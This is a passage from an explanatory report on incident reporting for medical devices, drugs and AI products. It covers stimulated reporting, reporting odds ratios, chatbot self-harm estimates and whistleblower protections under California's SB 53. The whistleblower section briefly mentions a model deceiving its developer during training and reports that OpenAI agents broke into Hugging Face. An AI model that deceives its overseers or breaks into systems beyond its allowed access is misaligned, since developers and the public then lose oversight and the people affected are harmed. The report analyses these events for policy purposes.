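Many reports were also hard to classify. The form offers three main types of event: malfunction, injury and death. Both deaths in the data involved users of the glucose monitor, but one turned out to be unrelated to the device, and nothing indicated that the device had contributed to the other. Another report, filed as an injury, concerned a patient whose heart scan had been wrongly read as clear. The manufacturer traced this to an analyst's mistake, so Babic and colleagues consider the classification inaccurate. This seems too strict, because by their own account an event can be reportable when user error contributed to it, and a regulator would want to know about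 software that people often misuse.

A form that asks only whether the AI malfunctioned would invite people to leave out problems with how it was used or with the data it was given. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 reports about machine-learning devices, of which 16% described actual harm. Problems with how people used the devices accounted for only 7% of the events but were about four times as likely as other problems to involve harm. Most of the other problems began with the data going into the software, such as a defective scan.

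A form about one patient cannot capture some AI failures. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that tells a patient they have an 80% chance of a disease. If the patient is healthy, the device may still have been right, since one in five such patients should be. But if it gives the same answer to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong. No doctor would see this in a single case, and MAUDE has no category for it. A device can also become less accurate when a hospital uses it on patients unlike those in its training data, without anything a nurse would call a malfunction.

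Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers tell the FDA every three months about significant changes to a device's training data or the conditions in which people use it, and check its performance across groups of patients. This would reveal problems that individual reports cannot. But manufacturers would be checking their own products, and given the record of late and misfiled device reports, the FDA could not simply take their word for the results.

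Reports about AI devices can be hard to find once they are in a regulator's database. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, reviewed 20 regulators' databases and found that most did not label devices as using AI, largely because the standard naming systems have no term for it. The FDA keeps a separate list by hand, but Ong and colleagues doubted that every device on it belonged there. In many countries the manufacturer decides whether to call its product AI, and may do so with investors in mind. Even a correct label shows only that the device contains AI, so a report of a patient injured by a labelled scanner may concern a fault in the motor rather than the AI software.

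### Turning news into incidents

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor often receive many accounts of one event. Counting each account as a separate incident makes harm appear more common than it is, while merging accounts of different events drops some harms from the count.

Human editors at the AI Incident Database decide which incident each new report belongs to. A "report" here is usually a news article, and an "incident" is the event it describes. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used an October 2024 copy of the database that contained 3,805 reports of 815 incidents, so counting reports would have overstated the number of incidents almost fivefold.

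Matching reports to incidents takes some judgement. After a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, one headline reported that 54 workers were treated, while another reported that 24 went to hospital. An editor has to recognise that both describe the same accident. The database also has a category for "variants", events that closely resemble an earlier incident in cause and harm, so a person who counts only incidents could miss repeated harm from the same fault.

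The OECD's monitor instead groups articles using a four-day window, which leaves duplicates, as Mengesha and colleagues found in their search for chatbot cases. A death might produce one entry when it happens, another when the family sues and a third at the trial.

A longer window would join more of these stories, but it would also merge more separate events, such as two similar robotaxi crashes a week apart. Matching reports by the date and place of the harm would be better than matching them by the date of the article, but it depends on people supplying those details, and MAUDE shows that they often don't.

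### Sorting reports by machine

Russo and colleagues trained a small language model to compare each report's title and text with the incidents already in the database and rank the most likely matches. The correct incident was among the top three for 98% of the reports in the test, compared with 58% for a standard keyword method. With titles alone, the model's score fell to 77%, so even with a good model, accurate matching requires a reasonably full description. The database requires descriptions of only slightly more than 80 characters.

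Every report in the test belonged to an incident already in the database, so the 98% doesn't measure whether the model can recognise a new incident, which is the hardest part of an editor's work. The model would suggest three existing incidents for every report, even the first report of a harm nobody had seen before, and a hurried editor might pick the closest one. For a channel meant to detect new dangers, filing a new incident under an old one is a worse mistake than creating a duplicate, which someone can merge later.

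Drug regulators have tried machines on a wider range of tasks. Ball and Dal Pan (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence” for Pharmacovigilance*, collected results from the FDA and the pharmaceutical industry. They compared them using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the machine's selections that are correct) with recall (the share of the relevant cases that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

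A perfect score is 1.

| Task | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Identifying the reporter's occupation | up to 0.91 |
| Deciding whether a report has enough detail to judge the cause | above 0.80 |
| Deciding whether a side effect is serious | 0.76–0.79 |
| Recognising possible anaphylaxis after a flu vaccine | 0.76 |
| Judging whether the drug caused the side effect | 0.71 |
| Finding the sentences that describe the side effect | as low as 0.36 |

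These tools are old, and current language models would probably do much better on several of the tasks, but the results still show which tasks are difficult. The tools did best at picking out a simple fact and worse at judging seriousness or cause, which is most of triage.

An F1 score can also hide the most important error, which is missing a serious report. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 reports are serious. One machine flags 100 reports, of which 78 are serious, so it misses 22. Another flags 144, of which 95 are serious, so it misses only five. Both have an F1 score of 0.78. A safety office should prefer the second machine, even though its staff would have to read 44 more reports. Ball and Dal Pan likewise note that recall may be the more important measure when the aim is to find side effects that the law requires companies to report.

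There is little recent evidence. Ong and colleagues tried automated text analysis on reports about AI devices and found that it was not accurate enough for their purposes because the material was too complex. They give no error rate, so their result is weak evidence of how well the best current models would do.

Software should be compared with the people who do the work now, and their record is poor. An internal audit at NHTSA found that screeners had annotated about half of the complaints incorrectly or left out critical information. In *Nurse and Other Healthcare Managers' Experiences and Recommendations*, managers who handle hospital incident reports complained that human classification was often inconsistent, and asked for AI to group similar incidents. Ball and Dal Pan sensibly propose that people and software together should do at least as well as the people did alone.

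CIOMS, an international council of medical science organisations, also holds in *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) that AI in drug safety is useful only with human decision-making. The report covers how to evaluate a person and a machine together and what to disclose about a model's performance. Its worked examples include extracting data from reports and finding duplicates.

Human oversight of automated triage helps only if people see the system's mistakes, including the serious reports it rejects and the files it fails to open, as happened with GM's files. An office that uses automated triage should therefore count the files going in and coming out, and have people regularly reread some of the rejected reports.

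Letting software set the order in which staff read reports would be safer than letting it close cases. Managers in three of the six groups in the hospital study wanted an immediate alarm for serious reports, and a language model could provide one even if some of the alarms were false. Software that recognises reports that lack detail could also be valuable, provided the office uses it to ask for more. The complaint about the crashed Cobalt gave so little detail that it would have been among the first discarded if the office had used such software to discard reports.

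### Designing a channel that keeps track of its reports

A channel should send a receipt with a case number as soon as a report arrives. The sender can use it to prove that they reported the problem, add details later and ask what happened. Without a receipt, a person whose report was lost to a software fault has no reason to send it again. Case numbers also help the office see which reports nobody has opened. This matters especially in California, where the law does not require anyone to review reports from the public.

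The best time to ask follow-up questions is just after someone submits a report, while they still remember the event and are looking at the screen. A driver who reports a failed air bag could then see a question about where the car was hit. The form should accept the report first and make the extra questions optional, because a long compulsory form would put some people off. Software could choose the questions, and staff could phone about the most serious cases.

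Every general safety form should also have a field for AI involvement, with "don't know" as an option. Many people can't tell whether a product uses AI, so the form should ask for the product's name and version, which staff can check against a list. The version is important because AI products change after they go on sale. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received software updates. Without the version number, an investigator may test software that no longer has the fault. The form should ask separately what the AI produced and what the person did with it, so that staff can tell misuse from malfunctions.

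Finally, a channel should publish how long it takes to read reports and decide what to do about them. Managers should not have to calculate these times by hand, but in *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software*, hospital staff described compiling statistics manually because their software was slow and limited. The published times should include open cases, because an office that counts only closed ones can improve its average by leaving difficult cases open. NHTSA must by law answer petitions for defect investigations within 120 days, but it took 695 days to deny one. Its staff said denials took longer partly because their leaders wanted time to word them tactfully. Publishing times could also tempt an office to close cases carelessly, so it should publish how many of the reports it set aside were found to deserve attention on a second reading.

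## Why more reports need not mean more harm

If an office that handles its reports well receives three times as many this year as last year, it still can't tell from the count whether harm has increased. The count equals exposure × harm per use × the share of harms that people report, and any of the three may have changed.

In an invented example, people have a million conversations about medicines with a chatbot in one year. One conversation in 1,000 leads to harm, and people report 2% of those harms, so the office receives 20 reports. The next year it receives 60. Here are four possible explanations:

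| | Conversations | Harms per 1,000 | Share reported | Harms | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 million | 1 | 2% | 1,000 | 20 |
| Use has tripled | 3 million | 1 | 2% | 3,000 | 60 |
| Each conversation is three times as dangerous | 1 million | 3 | 2% | 3,000 | 60 |
| People are three times as likely to report | 1 million | 1 | 6% | 1,000 | 60 |
| All three have changed | 4 million | 0.5 | 3% | 2,000 | 60 |

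In the last row, a conversation is half as likely to cause harm as before, yet reports have still tripled. The explanations also call for different responses. If conversations have become more dangerous, the developer should find out what changed in the model. If people have only become more willing to report, the chatbot is as dangerous as before, and the office is learning about more of the harm.

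The formula leaves out mistaken reports, in which people blame the product for a harm it did not cause. Publicity can increase both mistaken reports and correct ones. Stimulated reporting is when publicity, warnings or lawsuits increase reports without a matching increase in harm.

### The Eltroxin scare

About 70,000 New Zealanders were taking Eltroxin, a thyroid hormone tablet, when GlaxoSmithKline moved production of the tablets from Canada to Germany in 2007. The hormone stayed the same, but the tablets' inert ingredients, size and colour changed. The country's Centre for Adverse Reactions Monitoring had received 14 reports about the hormone in about 30 years. In the next 18 months it received more than 1,400, about 2,000 times the earlier rate.

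The timing suggests that publicity increased reporting. BPJ's *New formulation of Eltroxin*, an article for New Zealand doctors, shows that the centre received 43 reports about the new tablets between October 2007, when the first arrived, and mid-June 2008, when the news media took up patients' complaints. A later count by bpac shows that it received another 419 in the seven weeks to 4 August. Reports peaked at 492 in September and fell to 21 in November, after news that officials were approving another brand. Yet about 80% of patients on the hormone were still taking the new tablets in June 2009, so patients stopping the tablets can't explain most of the drop.

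Regions with more news coverage also had more reports per head. Auckland, where the media paid the story less attention, had 31% of the population but 16% of the reports. Three regions where local newspapers covered it heavily had 22% of the population and 41% of the reports, or 3.6 times as many per head as Auckland.

In *Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported*, Faasse, Gamble and colleagues compared side effect reports from the month before each of three television stories with those from the month after. After the first story, the median number of side effects that people reported each day rose from 0 to 13.5. After the second, it rose from 6 to 18.5, and only the side effects that the story had mentioned increased significantly. The third story had no clear effect on the total. The study had no comparison group, and journalists may have chosen symptoms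 that were already becoming more common, but it is unlikely that the tablets began to cause mainly the symptoms mentioned on the news just as the stories aired.

The tablets may still have harmed a minority of patients, although the publicity greatly exaggerated the problem. Independent tests found that the new tablets delivered the hormone as well as the old ones, and many patients reported symptoms that thyroid disease does not usually cause, such as itching and eye pain. But BPJ notes that up to 5% of patients may respond differently to a new version of a medicine even when it passes such tests. In New Zealand, that would be up to 3,500 people, more than the number of reports. Some patients' symptoms went away when they stopped the tablets and came back when they started again. Even before the coverage, reports were arriving at roughly 100 times the old rate.

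Israel switched to the new tablets in February 2011. An official inquiry had about 800 reports, but only 105 mentioned the standard blood test of thyroid function, and only 35 included laboratory results. *A Natural Experiment in Mass Media Modulated Pharmacokinetics After a Change in Tablet Formulation* (Kahan et al., 2013) instead examined the test results of 18,106 patients in one health plan. If the new tablets had been much weaker, more patients should have sought tests about six weeks after the switch. Testing did not surge until October, when news coverage peaked.

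The publicity also seems to have caused harm itself. Among 1,140 patients whose condition had been stable, 84.8% of test results were in the target range in February and only 67.5% in December. Very high readings, which usually mean a patient has stopped taking the tablets, rose from 0.5% of results to 3.8%. Kahan and colleagues read a small sample of these patients' records and found that nearly all had chosen to stop. The coverage also changed who went for a test, so these percentages may not hold for all patients. Still, some people probably became ill because news stories frightened them into stopping a medicine they needed.

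Much the same happened in France in 2017 with Levothyrox, another brand of the hormone. *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums* states that French patients reported about 32,000 side effects that year, equal to 42% of all those collected in a year.

### Official warnings and new drugs

A regulator's warning might have the same effect as television. Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulated Reporting*, tested this with reports in FAERS, the FDA's drug database. For 100 drugs that had been the subject of an FDA alert, they compared the number of reports in the two quarters before the alert with the number in the two quarters after. For 43 of the drugs, they could repeat the comparison around a "sham alert", an arbitrary date five quarters before the real one.

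Reports rose by at least 1% after 21 of the 43 real alerts and 25 of the 43 sham ones. They rose by at least 50% after seven of each. Counting only reports of the side effect named in the alert made little difference over two quarters. The abstract mistakenly gives the counts of 21 and 25 as percentages, and other papers have repeated the error.

Over a full year, reports of the side effect in question typically fell by 5% after a real alert but rose by 59% after a sham one. Warnings are unlikely to suppress reports that much, so the sham dates were probably a poor comparison. The year after each sham alert was the year before the real one, and the FDA may have issued some alerts because reports were rising. If so, the comparison would tend to hide any increase in reporting that the alerts caused.

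Hoffman and colleagues also had no data on prescriptions. If a warning makes patients twice as likely to report a side effect but halves the number who take the drug, the number of reports stays the same. Every author had a financial interest in the study's funder, a company that analyses FAERS data and would benefit if people trusted the data.

A publicly funded study reached a similar but more qualified conclusion. Moore, Morrow and colleagues (2020), in *US Food and Drug Administration Safety Advisories and Reporting to the Adverse Event Reporting System*, examined 16 FDA warnings and could assess 14. After four of those 14, reports of the side effect rose sharply relative to other reports about the same drug. Three more were followed by smaller increases, and seven by no clear change.

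The largest rise followed a 2011 warning that pioglitazone, a diabetes drug, might cause bladder cancer. Reports of this to the FDA rose from 63 in the two years before the warning to 1,351 in about a year afterwards. Patients later filed more than 10,000 lawsuits, which ended in a $2.4 billion settlement. Moore and colleagues think lawyers' advertisements probably made more people aware of the link, although only two of the reports in the year after the warning were marked as related to litigation. They also point out that lawyers could not have found so many clients unless many patients really had the disease. FDA officials have said that reports connected to lawsuits can affect the search for new dangers (Brennan, 2019, *FDA Officials Explain When Litigation Can Impact Drug Safety Signals*).

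The EU has tried to increase reporting by putting some medicines on a public list for additional monitoring. Segec, Slattery and colleagues (2020), in *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?*, looked at 11 active substances and found no immediate jump in reports for any of them, only a gradual rise. The number of people who hear about an official notice may matter more than the notice itself, but this is a guess, because none of these studies measured news coverage.

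Researchers have also long believed that reports about a new drug peak at the end of its second year on the market and then fall quickly. This is called the Weber effect, after a 1984 paper on anti-inflammatory drugs in the UK. Under British guidelines at the time, doctors were supposed to watch new drugs especially closely for two years, which may explain the peak. Weber wrote that reports of mild reactions declined while reports of serious ones stayed fairly constant, which later accounts often omit.

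*The Weber Effect and the United States Food and Drug Administration's Adverse Event Reporting System* (Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues, 2014) looked for this pattern in about 335,000 reports on 62 drugs approved between 2006 and 2010. Reports generally rose for three quarters and then levelled off. Of the 42 drugs with enough data, only six had a significant decline after the second year. This study came from the same company and also lacked data on use. If more patients take a drug each year and the number of reports stays flat, reports per patient are falling, so a weaker Weber effect could be hidden in the totals. Hoffman and colleagues do cite a study that adjusted for use and found no Weber effect. More recently, *Diverging Safety Signals* found the pattern for one of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy.

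An office shouldn't assume, then, that a fall in reports about a two-year-old product is simply what happens to products of that age.

### Comparing reports with other reports

When analysts don't know how many people use a product, they can compare the mix of reports about it with the mix of reports about everything else. They sort all the reports into four groups:

| | Reports of the harm in question | Reports of anything else |
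|---|---|---|
| The product in question | a | b |
| All other products | c | d |

The reporting odds ratio is:

(a / b) / (c / d)

Imagine a channel with 10,000 reports, of which 200 concern one chatbot. Of those 200, 20 are about self-harm and 180 are about other things. Among the reports on all other products, 100 are about self-harm and 9,700 are not:

(20 / 180) / (100 / 9,700) = 10.8

Self-harm thus makes up a much larger part of the complaints about this chatbot than about other products. To allow for chance, analysts calculate a 95% interval:

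exp( ln(ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d) )

The interval here runs from 6.5 to 17.8. The chatbot easily meets the typical rule used in *Drug spectrum and disproportionality signals for diabetes insipidus in FAERS*, which treats a ratio as a signal if there are at least three reports of the harm and the bottom of the interval is above 1.

The ratio's main advantage is that growth in use does not affect it. If twice as many people use the chatbot and they send twice as many reports of every kind, the ratio is still 10.8. Publicity that increases all complaints about the chatbot by the same proportion does not change the ratio either.

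Publicity about one harm doesn't cancel out. Suppose that a television programme about the chatbot and self-harm prompts 40 more people to report self-harm, and that all 40 either describe old events or are mistaken about the cause:

(60 / 180) / (100 / 9,700) = 32.3

The ratio has tripled without any new harm. The interval now runs from 22.7 to 46.0, entirely above the old one. The interval accounts only for chance, so the extra reports would make an analyst more confident in a figure that publicity has distorted.

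Publicity about one product can also hide a danger in another. If the programme had been about a rival and had prompted 400 reports of self-harm involving other products, the first chatbot's ratio would have fallen from 10.8 to 2.2, though the chatbot itself had not changed. A scare as large as the French one could lower the ratios of many products at once.

A high ratio does not establish that the product caused the harm. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* explains that the ratio also cannot be used to estimate how common the harm is or to rank products by risk. If the chatbot's developer halved the number of unrelated complaints by fixing some billing errors, the ratio would double to 21.6, making the chatbot look worse after an improvement. Researchers often forget these limits. The same paper cites a review of 100 randomly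 chosen studies, which found that many overstated the evidence that a drug had caused a side effect. The ratio is still useful for deciding which reports to investigate first.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The best attempt to separate exposure from harm for AI is Mengesha and colleagues' study of chatbots and self-harm. Their estimate of about 4 million harmful conversations in 2025 has a counterpart for 2024:

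| United States | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations in which the chatbot responded poorly | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Individual cases in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 6 | × 3 |
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor, without duplicates | 1 | 3 | × 3 |

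The first row is the exposure and the second is the harm. Harm grew more slowly than exposure, so harm per conversation fell:

(4 / 2.4) / (12 / 4) = 1.67 / 3 = 0.56

Chatbots responded poorly in about 60% of these conversations in 2024 and 33% in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues print the fraction as 3/1.7 instead of 1.7/3, but their answer of 0.55 is about right.

The last two rows can't be compared with the second, because they count grave events that reached the news, while the second counts inadequate replies. The database cases tripled from two to six, as exposure did, but with only eight cases this means very little. If each case had been equally likely to fall in either year, the split would be at least this uneven almost 30% of the time.

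The estimates in the millions rest on several assumptions. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that about 34 million Americans used chatbots in a given week in January 2024, and 243 million in December 2025. They applied OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15% to all of 2024 and 2025, and assumed that 60% of responses were poor through July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

The 0.15% makes the totals uncertain, because it comes from late 2025 and people may have used chatbots differently in early 2024. If the true figure for 2024 was 0.25%, there were already 4 million poor responses that year and harm did not rise at all. But the same error would hardly affect harm per conversation, because it would change the number of poor responses and the number of conversations by the same proportion.

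Harm per conversation depends mainly on how often the chatbots responded poorly, and here the evidence comes from one company's tests of its own models. OpenAI used conversations it considered challenging, so the rates may be too high for ordinary ones. Other companies' chatbots may also have improved less. Suppose they handled 35% of the conversations in 2025 and still responded poorly 60% of the time, while ChatGPT did so 33% of the time. The overall rate would be:

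0.65 × 33% + 0.35 × 60% = 43%

That is still well below 60%, so the improvement remains under this test, though it is smaller. It may not hold for every group of users. Most of the well-known suicide cases involve teenagers, many of whom use companion chatbots designed to agree with them, and an average over all chatbots could hide a worsening among these users.

The annual totals also don't show how the number of poor responses changed during 2025. By the study's figures, chatbots gave about 31,000 poor responses a week in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%) and about 29,000 a week in December 2025 (243 million × 0.15% × 8%). The weekly number must have climbed until July 2025, then dropped steeply when OpenAI introduced a better model. A reader who saw only the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million would think harm was still rising at the end of the year. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge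 that their method cannot detect a rise and reversal within a period.

After roughly allowing for uncertainty, they give a 59% probability that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell, a 32% probability that the trends are too unclear to classify, and a 10% probability that both rose.

### Publicity and AI databases

No published study seems to have measured how news coverage affects complaints about AI products, but there are signs that publicity distorts the public databases. Mengesha and colleagues counted at least 10,014 conversations across the AI Incident Database's 12 entries on chatbots and self-harm for 2025. Two entries accounted for nearly all of them, and one of those was based on OpenAI's statement about its own users. Another company with the same problem that published nothing would have added nothing to the count, so a simple ranking of companies would make the one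 that disclosed more look worse.

The databases can also generate the publicity themselves. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI Incident Database published a blog post stating that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran an article whose headline attributed a similar claim to a "study". Articles like this can lead journalists to look for more cases, which the database may then collect.

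Companies' own disclosures do little to balance this. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the involved companies' filings to the US securities regulator. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

Abraham and colleagues try to correct the databases' counts with methods from public health, where officials have to act on incomplete and delayed case counts. They sort each type of AI harm into one of six phases:

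1. No evidence that it has occurred
2. Rare
3. Expanding rapidly, without effective controls
4. Persistently common, without effective controls
5. Persistent, but reduced by controls
6. Rare because controls are working

To find the phase, they first estimate how many recent incidents have yet to appear in the database. The delay averaged 170 days for the 75 incidents they studied involving self-driving cars, so an apparent decline in the latest few months may only mean that the entries have not been written yet. They then divide the estimated number of incidents by exposure and, finally, adjust for media attention using the number of Google searches on the subject.

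For self-driving cars, exposure is easy to measure because California requires companies to report the miles they test. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used the number of people who had bookmarked eight popular open-source tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This is a poor measure of use, since a fraudster can use a tool without bookmarking it. Using searches for "deepfake" to adjust for media attention would also remove some of the real increase, because people search for the term more often when there is more fraud, not only when there is more publicity.

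Abraham and colleagues concluded that no model of this kind is adequate on its own and that a panel of experts should decide on the phase, using the statistics as an aid. This is sensible, although news coverage can influence the experts too. They should see the adjusted and unadjusted figures side by side, with the exposure estimate stated separately so that they can challenge it.

### When publicity helps

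Stimulated reports can help people discover what has gone wrong, even though they are bad for measuring trends. In Israel, doctors at first did not connect their patients' symptoms with Eltroxin because they did not know the tablets had changed. The Israeli health ministry did not know about the earlier wave of reports in New Zealand. According to Kahan and colleagues, the manufacturer had attributed that wave mostly to the media and did not mention it when registering the new tablets. *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* concludes that this omission prevented the ministry from taking precautions, which could have been as simple as telling doctors about the change and asking them to monitor patients. The New Zealand reports would have been a useful warning despite being a very poor measure of how many people the tablets had harmed.

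AI companies also change their products without telling every user, so a burst of complaints after a news story might be the first sign that an update has gone wrong. Publicity may be especially useful for revealing harms that build up slowly, because relatives may not suspect that a chatbot was involved until they read about a similar case.

An office could even create publicity deliberately, for example by running a month-long campaign that asks the public to report AI errors in medical notes. Staff would use these reports to learn about the errors and exclude that month from any trend.

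### How to detect stimulated reporting

To detect stimulated reporting, an office needs to record publicity as well as reports. For each instance of publicity, it should log the date, the product, the particular harm, and roughly how many people the coverage reached and where. The log should include news stories, lawsuits, law firms' advertisements, official warnings and companies' disclosures.

Any explanation of a change in the number of reports should also consider changes in the rules. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions of ADHD* attributes a rise in German reports between 2017 and 2018 to new EU duties on drug companies, and suggests that reports later fell because people were busy reporting reactions to COVID-19 vaccines instead. New York's new law will probably increase reports from developers in the same way, even if their models become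 safer.

With the dates in hand, staff can adapt Moore and colleagues' method and calculate a reporting odds ratio that compares the same product before and after the publicity. For pioglitazone, 1,351 of the 1,687 reports after the warning concerned bladder cancer, compared with 63 of the 700 before it:

(1,351 / 336) / (63 / 637) = 40.6

A high figure shows that the mix of reports changed after the warning, but either publicity or a real increase in harm could have caused the change. A few further checks can help distinguish between the two.

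The most useful check is to sort reports by when the harm happened, since publicity today cannot change how many people a product hurt last year. Suppose a channel normally receives 30 reports a month about a chatbot, 20 of them about events in the past month. After a documentary, it receives 120, but only 30 are about the past month. Total reports have quadrupled, while reports of recent events have risen by half, and the documentary probably caused some of that increase too. This check also catches backlogs. Moore and colleagues had to leave out one drug partly because the FDA received 26,000 old reports in a single quarter, after the manufacturer had failed to file them properly.

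Staff can also compare reports from different groups. After a Dutch television programme about statins in 2007, reports from patients peaked but reports from health professionals did not. If a faulty AI update were hurting users, clinicians would probably notice some of the harm too, though perhaps later. Staff can compare regions in the same way when media coverage is local, as it was in New Zealand.

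New products attract more attention than old ones, so comparing products at the same age is fairer. *Adverse Events Reported with Standard-Dose and High-Dose Aflibercept* compared two versions of an eye drug over the first 750 days after each was approved. Some apparent differences between them disappeared, including one in reports of a serious eye infection, but others remained.

The form could include an optional question about what prompted people to report. Not everyone will remember or answer honestly, but a sudden increase in people who mention the same programme would be strong evidence that it had prompted their reports.

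Finally, someone should fill in the log as events happen, without looking at the number of reports. Popular chatbots are in the news almost every week, so an analyst who starts from a peak in reports and searches backwards will almost always find some publicity to explain it.

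## Whistleblower channels in AI companies

News coverage can prompt users to report harms they have suffered, but some dangers arise before a product has any users. If a model deceives its developer during training, or a company leaves its worst test results out of a safety report, only employees and the few outsiders the company has given access are likely to know. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May 2026, two months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, but the public heard nothing at the time.

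Insiders also risk more by speaking than a patient or a chatbot user does. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused in 2024 to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, putting nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help. Those laws protect people who report lawbreaking, they argued, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

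### Who reads the report

An employee with a concern can take it to the company, a regulator or a journalist. The company can act fastest, since it can stop a test the same day, but the person who reads the report may work for the executive accused in it. A regulator is more independent, but its staff may not understand the technology or have the power to intervene. Journalists can put pressure on both, but the law tends to protect employees least when they go to the press.

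| Where the report goes | Who reads it | Protection against retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| The company | A manager or the staff of an internal channel, and in large frontier developers the directors too | SB 53 and California's general whistleblower law |
| California's attorney general | State officials, who may pass it to other agencies | The same |
| EU AI Office | A restricted group of its staff | EU Whistleblower Directive, from 2 August 2026 |
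| Journalists or the public | Anyone | None in SB 53 |

### What SB 53 protects

California's general whistleblower law lets any employee report a suspected violation of the law to a manager or a government agency. SB 53 created new violations that employees of AI companies can report. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, these include misleading public statements about catastrophic risk, a large developer's failure to follow its published safety framework, and failure to report a critical safety incident.

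The last of these lets employees challenge a company's decision that an event does not have to be reported. They need only "reasonable cause to believe" that the company broke the law, so the law can protect them even if they turn out to be wrong. SB 53's vague definition of a reportable event makes it easy for a company to stay silent, but it also helps an employee who disagrees. An OpenAI employee who thought the Hugging Face hack met the definition would probably have had reasonable cause, because outside analysts found the question arguable.

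SB 53 also gives a smaller group, called "covered employees", the right to report some dangers even when no law has been broken. The statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, protects them if they reasonably believe that the company is putting the public in "specific and substantial danger" through a catastrophic risk. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI notes that this definition could cover anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. A court may have to decide, and until it does, employees have to guess whether the law covers them before they report.

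For the law to protect them, covered employees must also report to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The law does not mention journalists or outside safety organisations, and "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. The list also omits Cal OES, even though that office receives companies' own incident reports. Employees can still tell Cal OES about a violation of the law.

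Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also run an internal channel that covered employees can use anonymously. The company must update an employee who files a report every month on its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

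Both rules address known weaknesses of such channels. The monthly update should keep people from giving up on reporting, as some doctors did after hearing nothing back about side effects they had reported. The quarterly rule makes it harder for one manager to suppress a complaint. ACFE and The IIA's *Building a Best-in-Class Whistleblower Hotline Program*, a survey of fraud examiners and internal auditors, quotes a Canadian examiner who had often seen compliance officers judge complaints about the company while reporting to its chief executive. Such officers could dismiss a complaint without the board hearing of it.

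LawAI warns that companies can probably work out who sent many anonymous reports, and that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them to try. If only three people saw the experiment that a report describes, leaving out the sender's name does little to hide their identity. An employee may use the reporting channel in "good faith", but SB 53 bars retaliation only if they also had reasonable cause for their belief. Someone who reports an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore lose their job if the company identifies them.

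If a company punishes a whistleblower, the rules of proof favour the employee. The employee must show that reporting more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway. This matters because employers can nearly always give another reason for the punishment. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 might not have helped her, because a danger to children falls below its catastrophic threshold and would be covered only if the company had also broken a law.

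The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, which is 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The threat of a lawsuit is the more serious deterrent, because a court can order the company to pay the employee's legal fees and can temporarily block the retaliation while the case continues. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) objects that SB 53 does not spell out back pay or damages, although the law lets employees seek remedies under other laws.

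LawAI's further criticism, that the state's channels have no confidentiality requirements, is too harsh. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the attorney general's whistleblower hotline, which SB 53 lets covered employees use, must keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review. SB 53 also exempts whistleblowers' reports to the attorney general from public-records requests.

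A more serious weakness is that an employee could report a grave but lawful danger to the right office, and that office might be unable to act. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law.

### The late amendments

The San Francisco Public Press found that early drafts of SB 53 would have protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Amendments in early September 2025, shortly before the bill passed, limited the new protections to employees in safety roles. The committee's analysis lists the removal of contractors among several changes made to address opponents' concerns.

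AI companies often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour, so removing contractors from the bill's protections leaves out people well placed to see problems. An expert group convened by Governor Newsom had recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said he could not recall the details of the late changes, and his office declined to name the people and organisations involved.

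Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He said that if too many people qualified, more of them might use the protections unfairly, and that companies had legitimate worries about trade secrets. The worry about secrets is weak, because SB 53 protects disclosures to officials and people inside the company, not to competitors or the press. The worry about unfair use is stronger, because wider coverage would bring more lawsuits from people fired for good reasons, and the rules of proof would make some of those suits hard for employers to defend against.

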